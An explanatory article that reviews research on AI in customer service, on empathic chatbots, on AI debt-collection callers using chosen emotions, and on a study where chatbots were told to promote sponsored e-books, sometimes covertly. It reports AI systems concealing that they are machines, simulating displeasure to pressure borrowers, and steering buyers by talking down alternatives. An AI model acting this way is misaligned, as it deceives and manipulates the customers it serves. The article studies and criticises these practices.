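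Whether this helped depended on why the customer had written. Sentiment barely improved among people complaining again about the same problem, even though they got faster replies. Many of them had recurring problems, such as failed deliveries, which no message could fix.

Sentiment improved notably among customers who wanted to cancel a subscription. The AI helped workers find out why customers were leaving and suggest alternatives. Some may have found a plan that suited them better, while others may have been talked into keeping something they didn't want. Both groups could have ended the chat in a good mood, so readers can't tell good advice from successful pressure by the sentiment score.

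Fast replies sometimes backfired. Many customers had first dealt with a chatbot, which had failed to understand some of them. When a human with AI help then answered very quickly, these customers suspected they were still talking to a machine. Slower replies improved their sentiment.

Zhang and Narayandas suggest two remedies. Companies could deliberately delay the AI's suggestions, or tell customers that a human is answering and that AI only offers suggestions. The second seems clearly better because it deals with the suspicion honestly and without slowing the reply. A delay makes customers wait for the sake of appearances and hides the AI's part in the reply.

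The other, much larger study is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which followed 5,172 workers providing technical support to business customers. Their employer gradually introduced an assistant based on an early GPT model, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and newer and less skilled workers improved the most. Customers' messages became more positive, and fewer customers asked to speak to a manager.

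Requests for a manager are a useful measure because researchers can observe them without using software to guess customers' moods. But fewer requests could mean either that workers solved the problems or that they sounded more confident. Customers were nicer to the workers, but Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found little average change in customer satisfaction or in the share of problems resolved, as Ni and colleagues point out.

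### Showing workers the caller's emotion

*Half human, half machine* (2020) comes closest to testing mood detection itself, but it is the oldest and weakest of these studies. Henkel, Bromuri and colleagues studied 40 service workers at the call centres of two Dutch pension funds, who took 2,459 calls over four weeks. A manager randomly assigned half of the workers to use emotion recognition software, but taking part in the study was voluntary.

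The software classified the customer's voice every three seconds as angry, afraid, happy, surprised, disgusted, sad or neutral. It showed the result to the worker as an emoticon and gave no advice on what to do. Henkel and colleagues had trained it on about 28,000 short clips labelled by people with call centre experience. On calls it hadn't been trained on, it detected 67% of the cases of each emotion on average, and 67% of its labels were correct.

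After each call, workers answered a few questions on a seven-point scale. Workers with the software said they had tried harder to change the customer's emotions (4.87 against 3.19) and had succeeded more (5.12 against 3.89). Workers also recorded the customer's main emotion at the start and end of the call. Of the calls that began with a negative emotion, 8.4% also ended with one in the software group, compared with 18.1% in the control group. Workers with the software found calls slightly more stressful, but felt about as good during them as the control group did.

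If these results are right, the software more than halved the share of unhappy callers who stayed unhappy. But the workers reported all the figures themselves, and one group had been watching a display of the customer's emotions. A worker who sees a smiling emoticon at the end of a call may well record the customer as happy even if they aren't. Henkel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out, and suggest that future researchers have outsiders judge the recordings.

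Even if callers did end up happier, the software's accuracy may not be the reason. A row of emoticons constantly reminds workers to pay attention to feelings, and a note stuck to the screen might do the same. A better experiment would give the control group a reminder, or a display that didn't depend on the caller's voice.

The other experiments can't fill this gap. A language model that drafts a reply has the customer's words in front of it, so it may respond to an angry tone without producing a mood score. But it also saves typing and suggests solutions that a new worker might not know, which could improve customers' experience too. Zhang and Narayandas found that AI improved sentiment, but they had no group whose AI ignored the customer's mood. To measure what sentiment awareness adds, a company would have to give two groups of workers the same assistant and let it take mood into account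 for only one of them. None of these studies did that. They give fairly good evidence that AI suggestions can make customers' experience more pleasant, but almost no evidence that detecting emotion causes the improvement.

### Sentiment, empathy and solved problems

Sentiment is a convenient outcome measure because software can score every chat, whereas only 15% to 17% of Alibaba's customers left a rating. But it is a poor measure of empathy, because it shows at best how the customer feels afterwards, not how the worker treated them. At Alibaba, workers expressed the same empathy after emotional handovers as after technical ones, yet customers' ratings differed widely between the two. A worker could also cheer up a customer with a large refund without showing any sympathy.

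Sentiment isn't a reliable sign of a solved problem either. Suppose two customers report a missing parcel. The first gets a warm apology and a promise that the parcel will arrive tomorrow, writes "thank you so much" and leaves. The second gets a blunt message with a full refund and replies "fine". Sentiment software would score the first chat higher. If the parcel never arrives, the first customer has had much worse service, but the score won't reflect that because the chat ended before the promise was broken.

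In the Alibaba experiments, customers' ratings of the service changed without a clear change in how often it solved their problem, as measured by repeat contacts. Ratings rose when AI helped human workers and fell when the AI finished chats alone, but repeat contacts stayed about the same in both cases.

Repeat contacts are a better measure of whether the problem is solved, but a customer who gives up doesn't come back either. A company could cut repeat contacts to almost nothing by making its service hard enough to reach. It would learn more by asking a sample of customers a week later whether the problem was fixed. Other kinds of experiment are easier, because laboratory studies can vary the wording of an apology and hold everything else constant, and studies of debt collection can count who repays.

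## Chatbots that tell angry customers they understand

Human service workers can often calm an angry customer by saying "I share your frustration". A chatbot can say the same thing at almost no cost, which gives companies a reason to try it. Elizabeth Han, Dezhi Yin and Han Zhang tested this in three experiments, published in the journal MIS Quarterly in April 2026, and found that a chatbot's expressions of empathy made customers less satisfied.

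This tailoring is much simpler than choosing an offer. The chatbot detects negative emotion in the customer's messages and changes only the wording of its reply. Customers can also see it happening, which is part of the problem.

### Why the empathy backfired

The chatbots in a University of South Florida study acknowledged and mirrored customers' negative emotions, according to the university's summary, *USF study reveals chatbots with empathy can worsen customer reactions*. In at least one experiment, participants dealt with a live language model. Empathy from a human worker still helped, according to a second university summary, *When an empathetic chatbot can make things worse* (2026).

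Han, Yin and Zhang attribute the result to reactance, the psychological term for how people respond when someone crosses a boundary or threatens their sense of control. The chatbot's message shows that it has recognised the customer's emotion, and customers dislike the idea that a machine can do this. Their discomfort makes the chatbot seem less competent, so they think less of the service and feel less satisfied.

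The least obvious step is the one from discomfort to competence, since an intrusive chatbot might be expected to seem rude rather than incapable. But chatbots start at a disadvantage here. In *Understanding consumer reactions to chatbot service failures*, a Wizard of Oz experiment, customers took a failure worse from a chatbot than from a human, because they thought humans more competent. A customer who is still waiting for a refund may take a sentence about feelings as a sign that the chatbot has nothing better to offer. (The suspicion isn't baseless, since training a model to sound warm can make it less accurate.)

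The evidence is strongest for the first step, because researchers can assign the chatbot's wording at random. They can't assign how intruded upon a customer feels, so the order of the later steps is harder to establish. Someone who is already irritated may rate the chatbot lower on everything. The university's summaries also give the direction of the effects but not their size, so a manager can't tell from them whether a sympathetic sentence reduces goodwill a little or a lot.

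### Cheerful chatbots

The same three researchers had earlier studied positive emotion in *Bots with Feelings* (Han, Yin and Zhang, 2022). They ran the experiments in 2019 and 2020, according to McGill University's *Bots with feelings*, so the chatbots were much cruder than today's.

In the first experiment, 155 students asked for help with an item missing from an online order. Each dealt with either a human or a chatbot. The agent said which it was at the start, and was either neutral ("I am handling your request today") or cheerful ("I am delighted to handle your request today!"). Cheerfulness raised satisfaction with the human from 5.86 to 6.57 on a seven-point scale (Mitchell, Wall Street Journal, 2023). It made no significant difference for the chatbot, though about 39 people per group is too few to rule out a small benefit.

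The second experiment suggests why the average barely moved. As Georgia Tech's *Cheerful Chatbots Don't Necessarily Improve Customer Service* (2022) describes, 88 participants imagined returning a textbook and chatted with a neutral or a cheerful chatbot. They then rated whether they saw such dealings as social or as a plain transaction. These are the average scores that Mitchell reports:

| Customer's outlook | Measure | Neutral chatbot | Cheerful chatbot | Change |
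|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | Service quality | 5.22 | 6.11 | +0.89 |
| Social | Satisfaction | 5.46 | 6.35 | +0.89 |
| Transactional | Service quality | 6.43 | 5.86 | -0.57 |
| Transactional | Satisfaction | 6.71 | 6.28 | -0.43 |

These figures are more favourable to cheerful chatbots than the headlines suggested. The gain in satisfaction among social customers is about twice the loss among transactional ones, so cheerfulness would raise average satisfaction if more than about a third of customers were social. But the figures are shaky, because the 88 participants were split by chatbot and again by outlook, leaving roughly 20 people behind each average. Participants also described their outlook after the chat, so the chatbot's manner may have influenced which group they fell into.

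A third experiment, with 177 undergraduates, looked at the mechanism. Han explains in Delve's *Why Friendly AI Chatbots Don't Always Deliver Five-Star Customer Service* that two effects cancel out. Cheerfulness spreads to people even when it comes from a machine. But people don't expect machines to have feelings, and they tend to dislike it when a machine breaks that expectation by talking as if it did.

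Han advises companies to use past conversations or the current one to work out what kind of customer they are dealing with, and to have the chatbot express emotion only to the right people at the right time. This is sensible if the only problem is a mismatch of styles. But it requires the machine to study customers more closely, and in later experiments customers objected to a machine recognising their emotions at all.

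The 2026 experiments give companies a commercial reason not to mention a customer's mood, but companies could still measure it just as often. A chatbot that detects anger and simply replies with a shorter, plainer message avoids the awkwardness and gives the customer nothing to object to. Customers might prefer this, but they would know less about what the software was doing.

### Studies that found the opposite

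Other researchers have found that empathy from a chatbot helps. *Empathic chatbots* (Juquelier, Poncin and Hazée, 2025) describes the evidence as mixed, and the newest studies haven't settled whether it helps.

*No Hard Feelings*, by Efthymiou, Mari and colleagues, most directly challenges Han, Yin and Zhang's finding that empathy backfired when something had gone wrong. In the study, 394 people talked to a banking voice assistant that was either empathic or not, and that either worked properly or failed. Empathy raised satisfaction and reduced verbal aggression, and both effects were stronger when the assistant failed. The paper's explanation is also nearly the opposite of Han, Yin and Zhang's. Empathy made the assistant seem to have a mind, which made it feel more like a real presence, and customers liked that.

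The system was built on technology from Hume AI, which sells empathic voice software, and one of the researchers works there. That is a reason to treat the findings with some caution, but not to dismiss them, because the experiment was randomised and people spoke to a working assistant.

*Emotional artificial intelligence*, by Rohden and Espartel, reports three experiments with 643 participants. Participants found empathic chatbots warmer and more competent, and were more satisfied and readier to recommend the service. But the empathy in the first experiment was much milder than shared frustration. The 108 Portuguese participants imagined tracking a parcel. The control chatbot told them to type the parcel's number, and the "empathic" one first said that it hoped to help them find the package. Nobody in the scenario was angry, and the chatbot made no claim about anyone's feelings. This is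 evidence that politeness helps, and it doesn't conflict with the finding that customers dislike a machine that comments on their mood.

*Why Consumers Prefer Chatbots' Simulated Empathy* (2026) makes a different comparison, although its result looks contradictory. Across four experiments, 1,435 participants imagined good or bad events, for instance at work, in education or in a lottery, and shared them with a chatbot or a human. The listener responded with false empathy, neutrally or not at all. Participants preferred false empathy from a chatbot to false empathy from a human.

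Han, Yin and Zhang compared a chatbot that expresses empathy with one that doesn't. The two results can both be true, because customers could rate a chatbot's simulated empathy above a human's faked empathy and still prefer a chatbot that expresses none. For example, they might give the plain chatbot 5 out of 7, the one with simulated empathy 4.5 and the human 4.

Both studies start from the idea that people expect a chatbot to feel nothing. In *Bots with Feelings*, this expectation counts against the chatbot because its words don't fit what people think it is. In the simulated-empathy experiments, it helps the chatbot because nobody expects a machine to be sincere, whereas a human who fakes concern has let the other person down. The expectation probably helps most when people are sharing news and want a kind reply, and hurts most when they want something done.

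### What could reconcile the results

In *No Hard Feelings*, empathy helped most when things went wrong. That doesn't fit the plausible explanation that the seriousness of the failure matters, with friendly words being harmless when a customer is tracking a parcel but possibly harmful after a ruined holiday.

A more promising idea is that the effect of empathy depends on who caused the problem. *Chatbot Empathy in Customer Service* (Han, Yin and Zhang, 2022) proposes that empathy about a bad purchase makes a chatbot seem warmer, while empathy about the chatbot's own failure makes it seem less competent. "I'm sorry your suitcase arrived broken" sounds supportive, but "I understand how annoying it is that I keep misunderstanding you" reminds the customer that the chatbot works badly. The researchers called their evidence only suggestive, and the voice assistant is again a problem for the theory,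 because the failures there arose in the conversation with the assistant itself.

Solving the problem presumably helps, but it may not be enough. Zhang told Mitchell that transactional customers disliked emotion in a chatbot even when it had done what they wanted. Rutsatz (2026) describes five University of Augsburg experiments on restaurant robots that made mistakes, in which a human-like voice helped customers feel supported when the restaurant offered no money. If that holds for chatbots, warmth is most useful to a company as a cheap substitute for compensation, when the company isn't giving the customer anything else.

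Customers respond differently when they know that the speaker is a machine. Cheerful words raised satisfaction when a human used them but had no measurable effect when a chatbot did. This gives companies a motive to hide that the chatbot is a machine, since a customer who takes it for a person may respond to its sympathy as if a person had offered it. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, that would be deception. *When customers know it's AI* recommends that, where customers need real emotional care, companies instead present the AI clearly as an assistant and not as a stand-in for a human. Such openness may do little to put customers off, since the simulated-empathy experiments indicate that people stay just as willing to engage when they know that an algorithm generated the emotion.

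The last candidate is the difference between naming a feeling and claiming to share it. Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is understanding what someone feels, from affective empathy, which is feeling it too. A chatbot that says "nine days is a long time to wait, and that's frustrating" could be telling the truth, but most customers will not believe one that says "I share your frustration."

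The evidence is split on whether a chatbot should name a customer's emotion or express the same emotion itself. Kim, Kim and Chung (2026), in *Does AI-Driven Empathy Work in Healthcare Marketing?*, found that cognitive empathy worked better in a health chatbot when the illness carried no stigma. When it did, people responded best to a chatbot with no empathy at all. In an older experiment by Liu and Sundar, described in The Common Reader's *On "Feeling" Machines*, users preferred sympathy or affective empathy because cognitive empathy seemed cold. The MIS Quarterly experiments don't settle this, because their chatbots both acknowledged and mirrored emotions. If the reactance explanation is right, even naming an emotion is risky, since it shows that the machine has detected it.

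What the person came for explains most of these results. People who share news about their lives are inviting a conversation about feelings, but someone who wants a textbook refunded isn't, and someone with a stigmatised illness may want one even less. The voice assistant remains an exception, perhaps because speaking feels more social than typing. No one has yet tested the same empathic script by voice and by text after the same failure.

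Software misses most annoyance and often mislabels anger, so it is safer for a company to instruct its chatbot to acknowledge the customer's problem instead of their mood. A reply such as "We charged you twice, and I've refunded the second €40" shows that the chatbot has understood the complaint, without guessing how the customer feels.

### What people tell a chatbot that seems to understand

Empathy can also change what customers say. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 American users of general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT who had all at some point felt that a chatbot was empathic. The recruitment material did not mention privacy, to avoid attracting people already worried about it.

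The participants described empathy as having five parts: understanding a person, resonating with their emotions, caring about them, expressing support and helping. Most thought a chatbot can't resonate or care, and almost all saw its empathy as a programmed imitation. They still told chatbots highly sensitive things they would otherwise have kept to themselves. They opened up because the chatbot understood their situation in depth and gave useful advice.

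This finding casts doubt on whether a label saying "you are talking to an AI" will protect people. These users already knew that, and some raised the risk of oversharing before the interviewers had asked about privacy.

The 21 interviews can't show how common this is. There was no comparison group, and every participant had used chatbots for therapy or companionship, which is very different from disputing a phone bill. But Cao and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people disclosed more to a chatbot that talked about its own feelings. In a study of mental health screening, people found chatbots more judgmental than humans and were less willing to disclose information to them, because the chatbots seemed less able to understand them deeply (Temple University, 2025). Though these results seem to conflict, both are consistent with people disclosing more when they feel understood. If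 that is the reason, people will probably confide more as the models improve.

Memory makes this more important in customer service. The participants said a chatbot seemed understanding partly because it remembered details they had shared before. A company's chatbot can do this whenever it has access to the interaction history. A fuller record makes the chatbot seem more understanding, so customers tell it more, which adds to the record.

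A bank customer might ask a chatbot to cancel a late fee. The chatbot says that this sounds stressful and asks whether something has changed, and she replies that she lost her job in March. The bank can use this information to help her by cancelling the fee and offering a payment plan. But her reply also goes into her record, where software that ranks offers may later use it.

Suppose the software ranks offers by probability of acceptance times value, a simplified form of the Pegasystems formula. Before the chat, a fee waiver scores 0.40 × €30 = 12 and an expensive personal loan scores 0.05 × €150 = 7.5, so the waiver ranks first. People who have just lost their income are more likely to accept a loan. If her remark raises the loan's probability of acceptance to 0.20, the loan scores 30 and ranks first, unless the bank has written a rule to prevent this.

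The customer may also be more inclined to take the chatbot's suggestion. In an experiment summarised by Newswise, shoppers who dealt with an empathic version of Amazon's Alexa said they would be more willing to delegate tasks to it and trust its recommendations. The shoppers were only reporting their intentions, and people may be more careful when choosing a loan than when buying groceries.

The customer knows she told the bank about her job, but she cannot see that the remark moved a loan up a list a month later, and the loan offer will not mention it. A bank could keep the benefit and remove most of the danger by using what customers say about their troubles only for the request they were making at the time.

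## Debt collection calls with chosen emotions

A lender can also use a customer's record to decide how a caller should sound. In *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations*, Fang, Chang and colleagues report two randomised field experiments with a company that collects overdue loans. They compared human workers with AI callers instructed to show either positive or negative emotion. Nobody told the borrowers that a machine was calling.

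### Matching the tone to the payment record

Fang and colleagues treat an instruction as suitable if it calls for positive emotion towards borrowers with a minor delay and negative emotion towards borrowers who keep paying late. They mean suitable for collecting money, so a suitable tone could still be unfair to the borrower.

When the emotion was suitable, AI collected 49% to 94% more than human workers. Its advantage was greater when the suitable emotion was negative. When the emotion was unsuitable, AI collected less than humans.

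Both results have the same cause, according to Fang and colleagues. AI displayed the required emotion more accurately than people and never departed from its instructions, which helps if the instructions are good and hurts if they are bad. Human workers are less consistent, probably in part because of fatigue, but some of the inconsistency may be good judgement. A worker told to sound displeased might soften on hearing that the borrower's employer paid wages late, and the borrower might then be more willing to pay. The payment record alone can't show whether someone who has paid late three times was careless, ill or out of work.

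Other researchers agree that tone matters but not on which tone works. In *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, Hu, Yu and Liang (2025) report five field experiments with 123,946 chatbot calls and argue that companies should match a voice's emotional tone to the situation instead of looking for one best voice. *Carrots or sticks in debt collection services?* analyses 3,204 calls to people who were late for the first time. Moral appeals and social warnings both led to faster repayment, the appeals mainly by making borrowers happy and the warnings mainly by frightening them. Pressure therefore seemed to work even on people to whom Fang and colleagues would assign a pleasant caller, although a warning, unlike a displeased voice, gives the borrower a reason to pay.

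*DOES BOT GENDER MATTER?* (2025) suggests that calming people can work too. Female AI voices led to 28.3% higher odds that a borrower would express an intention to repay, apparently by reducing tension. The effect was stronger when the call began badly. If half of borrowers would have expressed that intention anyway, the share would rise to about 56%. However, borrowers who say they intend to repay may not do so.

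### A lender whose AI callers collected less

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* that AI callers at a large Chinese online lender recovered less money than human callers, and that the gap was still there a year later.

The lender's AI followed a fixed script. It confirmed the borrower's name, stated the debt and usually asked for payment within two hours. It then sorted the borrower's answer into one of seven categories and gave a prepared reply. Borrowers who asked for more time could have until the end of the day. If borrowers said they couldn't pay, the AI told them about late fees and damage to their credit record, and it might suggest that they borrow from family or warn that the company could contact their parents or colleagues. The script stayed the same however late the payment was. The software had no category for yelling, and if a borrower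 yelled, it ended the call with a standard closing message.

Choi and colleagues made two comparisons. The first relied on a company rule under which AI callers permanently kept nearly all debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less of principal remaining, while humans took over larger debts by the sixth day after the due date. A borrower who owes 295 yuan is much like one who owes 305, so a sudden difference in repayment at the cut-off probably comes from the type of caller. Economists call this method regression discontinuity.

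The second comparison was a randomised experiment on borrowers with larger debts who were late for the second time. AI called half of them from day 2 to day 5, and then humans took over. Humans called the other half from the start. The table shows how much less the lender recovered when it used AI, in yuan per 100 yuan overdue, with later payments counted as worth slightly less.

| Time since the due date | AI kept the debt (around the 300-yuan cut-off) | AI called first, then humans (randomised) |
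|---|---|---|
| Day 2, the first day of calls | 4 | 9 |
| Day 30 | 9 | 0.8 |
| Day 360 | About 5 | 0.7 |

The 4 in the first row is an underestimate of AI's shortfall, because AI also made the first calls on about 80% of the debts just above the cut-off. In the randomised experiment, the shortfall reached 12 yuan by day 5 and shrank quickly once humans took over.

The remaining 0.7 yuan is small, but almost a year of human calls did not remove it. Borrowers whom AI had called were also more likely to miss later payments. Among those called only by humans, 60% missed the next payment, and the rate was 2.3 percentage points higher in the AI group. The difference was still 1.3 points at the twelfth payment.

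Choi and colleagues suspect that AI calls alienate people from the lender. To check whether any weak first call does lasting harm, they looked at first calls made at the weekend or by inexperienced workers, and found no lasting gap in repayment. But even those human calls worked much better than AI calls, so the damage could come from a very ineffective first call rather than from AI itself.

Promises may explain part of the shortfall. In the first call that each borrower answered, AI was 21 percentage points less likely than human callers to obtain a promise to pay. Borrowers who promised an AI were also 20 points less likely to pay by the end of the day than those who promised a human. Choi and colleagues think a promise to a machine feels less binding. This is plausible, but borrowers choose whether to promise, so those who promise an AI may differ from those who promise a human.

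### Why the results differ

Fang and colleagues' AI collected 149% to 194% as much as human workers when it used a suitable emotion. In the randomised experiment at the Chinese lender, AI had collected about 67% as much as human workers after the first day of calls and 76% by day 5.

Better software helped the Chinese lender less than one might expect. Upgrades in 2021, mainly to speech recognition and language understanding, raised collections over the first five days by 3 yuan per 100 overdue. Human callers then collected less on day 6, because the easier borrowers had already paid, and the upgrades did not noticeably reduce the long-term damage. The technology may still be part of the explanation, since the cases entered collection between April 2021 and November 2022 and conversational AI has improved enormously since.

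Newer models could also have the opposite weakness. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that language models conceded too much when negotiating over debts. A lender can presumably correct this with instructions, but a model that converses fluently isn't necessarily good at collecting debts.

A bigger difference is that borrowers could easily tell that the Chinese lender's synthetic voice wasn't human, whereas they weren't told that Fang and colleagues' callers were AI. Two of that team, Zheng Fang and Xueming Luo, had earlier worked on a sales experiment, published in 2019 and summarised by Choi and colleagues. AI callers offering borrowers an attractive loan renewal did as well as proficient human callers, but their success rate fell by 80% if they began by saying that they were AI. The effect may differ in debt collection, where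 the call is unwelcome whoever makes it. At the Chinese lender, people were about as likely to hang up on a human as on an AI within the first ten seconds. If recognising the AI mattered, it was probably because borrowers then felt less obliged to pay.

Concealment can't be the whole explanation. Fang and colleagues' undisclosed AI also lost to humans when its emotion was unsuitable, so tone must have made a large difference too. The Chinese lender's randomised experiment involved only people who were late for the second time. These borrowers are fairly close to the "repeated delays" group, for whom Fang and colleagues recommend negative emotion. The lender's AI did threaten consequences, but it used the same script for everyone and didn't adjust its manner to the borrower's record.

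The borrowers' ability to pay probably also matters. Around the 300-yuan cut-off, AI's long-term shortfall was only about 2 yuan per 100 among borrowers with high credit scores, and it was largest among those with low scores. Borrowers who have forgotten a payment need only a reminder, which almost any machine can give, while those short of money have to decide which bill to leave unpaid.

Human callers at the Chinese lender were also strong competition for AI. They earned more when they collected more, and on the first day they called each borrower 29% more often than AI did. Before April 2022, they were also more likely to phone the borrower's relatives or colleagues in the first few days. The lender then stopped making these calls before day 5, but AI still collected 9.4 yuan per 100 less than humans through day 4, so calls to relatives and colleagues explain only part of the gap.

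The size of any gap depends on when researchers measure it. In the Chinese experiment, a 24% shortfall on day 5 shrank to about 1% after a year because many borrowers paid later. A gain from choosing the right emotion could shrink in the same way if it mostly gets borrowers to pay sooner.

The combination of an undisclosed AI and a well-chosen emotion seems the most likely explanation, but these experiments can't separate their effects. A lender could separate them by randomly varying both whether the AI identifies itself and whether it adapts its tone to the borrower.

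### When the displeasure is simulated

In Fang and colleagues' experiments, the emotion in the call varies, and the borrower's payment record determines which tone is suitable. The lender gains when the borrower pays more, and workers may gain if AI takes over calls they find stressful. Borrowers don't know that a machine is calling, and even those who guessed couldn't find out that the company had chosen a displeased tone to suit their record.

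The best defence of these calls starts from the fact that the borrower owes the money. Collectors also used emotion long before AI. Fang and colleagues cite a 1991 paper by Anat Rafaeli and Robert Sutton on how bill collectors and criminal interrogators use emotional contrast to influence people. A human collector who is told to sound disappointed is also acting, and has to do it all day.

*Better than Human?* (2024), an earlier version of the study by Choi and colleagues, provides some evidence of the strain on workers. Human callers who by chance received 2 percentage points more borrowers with low credit scores were 3.7 percentage points more likely to quit within three months. AI could therefore help workers by handling the hardest calls. The Chinese lender often did the reverse, having AI call first and giving humans the borrowers who still hadn't paid.

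The strongest objection is that simulated displeasure gets people to comply by making them believe another person disapproves of them. *AI in Debt Collection* (Goetze, Clajus and Stricker, 2026) provides some evidence that this belief matters. The researchers asked 3,514 people in Europe to read a scripted collection call with either a human or an AI. After adjusting for age, gender and country, they estimated that 19% of those who read the human call felt stigmatised, compared with 11% of those who read the AI call. Readers also found the human call slightly fairer and more empathetic. Two of the three researchers work for PAIR Finance, a debt collector. The participants were also only imagining the debt, so the figures may not apply to real calls.

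If borrowers feel less judged by a machine, an openly artificial caller could spare them some shame. An undisclosed AI that sounds displeased removes that benefit, because the borrower feels judged by what seems to be a person. Fang and colleagues nevertheless advise managers to "use negative-emotion AI strategically" to increase compliance.

The simulation is the weaker part of this objection, because human collectors fake emotions too. Concealing that the caller is an AI is harder to defend. It is deception in Carroll and colleagues' sense, and the borrower may pay partly because of the false belief. A legal duty to disclose AI callers, like the one in EU law, would end the concealment. The company could still give the borrower reasons to pay by stating the debt firmly and explaining the true consequences of not paying.

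Automation also makes it easier to keep up pressure on borrowers. Human callers get tired and their time costs money, so the Chinese lender's workers called less often as a debt aged. Its AI kept calling almost twice a day for nearly a year if a borrower still hadn't paid. The lender barred its human callers from using threats and profanity, but those rules would not prevent an AI from sounding disappointed on every call.

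Borrowers may eventually use similar methods. *EmoDebt*, by Long, Liu and colleagues, studies debt negotiations between AI systems and warns that a debtor's AI could simulate negative emotions to derail an AI collector.

### Whether borrowers end up better off

Neither Fang and colleagues' experiments nor the Chinese ones show whether borrowers were better or worse off, because repayment measures what the lender receives. Paying sooner can help the borrower. The Chinese lender mostly charged 24% annual interest plus a late fee of 0.1% a day, and reported borrowers to credit agencies after 90 days. On the average overdue amount of 1,128 yuan, paying 30 days earlier would save about 56 yuan if the lender waived nothing.

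The source of the money matters more. A borrower who had the cash but forgot the bill saves the full 56 yuan. One who pays with another loan at 24% saves only the late fee, about 34 yuan, and still has a debt. One who uses the rent money could lose far more than either sum. The lender records all three calls as equally successful.

The extra missed payments after AI calls are just as ambiguous. Borrowers might have harmed their own credit out of resentment, or they might have felt freer to pay for something more urgent first. To find out, researchers would have to track borrowers' other debts and essential spending, and ask how the calls affected them.

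AI could also change the terms of the debt instead of the tone of the call. An affordable instalment helps someone who has lost their income more than a caller's choice of emotion does. Lenders have begun to use AI to handle requests for more time or smaller payments, with staff reviewing cases in which the borrower still can't afford the new terms, according to PYMNTS's *What Happens When a Borrower Tells AI ‘Still Too Much’?* (2026).

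## Shopping assistants that promote sponsored products

A shop's chatbot can influence what people buy without sounding pleased or disappointed, because it also describes the products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) instructed a chatbot to promote certain e-books. 61% of people chose one of those books, compared with the roughly 20% expected from random choice. Most people didn't notice the promotion, and labelling the books as sponsored made little difference.

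### Choosing a free book

The three Princeton University researchers ran two experiments in January and February 2026 and registered their predictions and methods in advance. They recruited 2,012 people in the US who regularly read e-books. Each person browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, priced at $7.40 on average, and chose one to receive after the experiment.

Software randomly chose a fifth of the books each person saw and marked them as sponsored. The sponsored books were therefore no better or worse than the others on average, so any preference for them had to come from how the shop presented them.

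The researchers built five versions of the shop. In the search version, an ordinary results page put the sponsored books at the top without a label. In the chat placement version, a chatbot showed its recommendations in a row that people could swipe through. The sponsored book came first, but the chatbot described every book neutrally. The chat persuasion version looked the same, but the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books.

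The last two versions differed in how open the persuasion was. In one, people were warned that the chatbot would promote some books, and each of those books carried a "Sponsored" label. In the other, the researchers told the chatbot to promote the books so subtly that nobody would notice.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book after the truth came out |
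|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 2.9% | -1.2 points (may be chance) |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | -3.2 points |
| Chat persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | About -5 points |
| Persuasion with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | -5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | About -5 points |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no clear difference by itself. Instructing the chatbot to persuade raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34 percentage points. Salvi and colleagues point out that this nearly triples the rate in the search version, but that rate was barely above chance, so the tripling is less dramatic than it sounds. The results were similar for all five language models tested, which came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

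Concealment reduced the chatbot's added influence by about half. But 40.7% is still twice the rate expected by chance, and a company worried about complaints might find that an attractive compromise.

### Why the labels did so little

After choosing a book, people said whether they had noticed any bias, and those who had then named the books they thought the shop was promoting. Detection accuracy is the share of the named books that really were sponsored, with a zero for everyone who had noticed nothing. In the chat persuasion version, 22.3% of people noticed bias, and 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored:

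detection accuracy = 0.223 × 0.801 = 0.179

People who suspected the chatbot were usually right about what it was promoting, but few people suspected it.

With labels and a warning, 55.5% of people chose sponsored books, compared with 61.2% without them. The difference could be due to chance, but labels may still help, as the margins of error allow for anything from a reduction of about 12 points to a very slight increase. Even a 12-point reduction would leave nearly half of people choosing a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues ran the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, rather than randomly assigning people between the two.

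Detection accuracy reached only 35.1% for the labelled version, which is odd because the labels showed exactly which books the chatbot was promoting. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. Some may also have thought that a chatbot which openly promotes a book isn't biased, and answered accordingly. If so, more than 35% knew which books were sponsored, but knowing this didn't change many choices.

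On a search page, a label can help people skip an advertisement and read the other results. In a conversation, the chatbot that promotes the sponsored product also describes the others, so a label on the sponsored product doesn't show people that the chatbot is being unhelpful about the rest.

### Praise for one book and caveats for the others

Salvi and colleagues sorted the chatbot's techniques into eleven types, six that make a book more appealing and five that make it less appealing. Three language models searched the conversations for these techniques, and the researchers counted a technique only when all three models found it. The results closely matched the judgements of two human annotators.

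In the chat persuasion version, the chatbot exaggerated its praise of sponsored books 96 percentage points more often than its praise of other books. It also more often linked sponsored books to the reader's stated tastes (by 65 points), credited them with acclaim that couldn't be confirmed from the catalogue (43 points) and cited their popularity as a reason to read them (33 points). Outright falsehoods, such as an inflated rating or an invented award, were rare (3 points). In the labelled version, the chatbot occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

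For the books without a sponsor, the chatbot added caveats or warnings 55 points more often and gave flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. The other types were unfavourable comparisons, unverifiable criticism and false criticism.

Suppose a reader asks a chatbot for a funny book after a hard week. The chatbot calls the sponsored novel "exactly the warm, clever comedy you need tonight" and describes another as "a comic novel set in an office, though it starts slowly". Both descriptions could be true, and the reader has no reason to think the second is part of an advertisement.

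Talking down the alternatives seems to have mattered more than praise. Readers were 20.9 percentage points more likely to choose the sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats to every other book but not to the sponsored one than when it treated them evenly, with its other techniques held constant. The difference was 18.9 points for describing the other books flatly and 11.8 points for linking the sponsored book to the reader's tastes. Exaggerated praise had no clear association with readers' choices, probably because the chatbot used it nearly every time.

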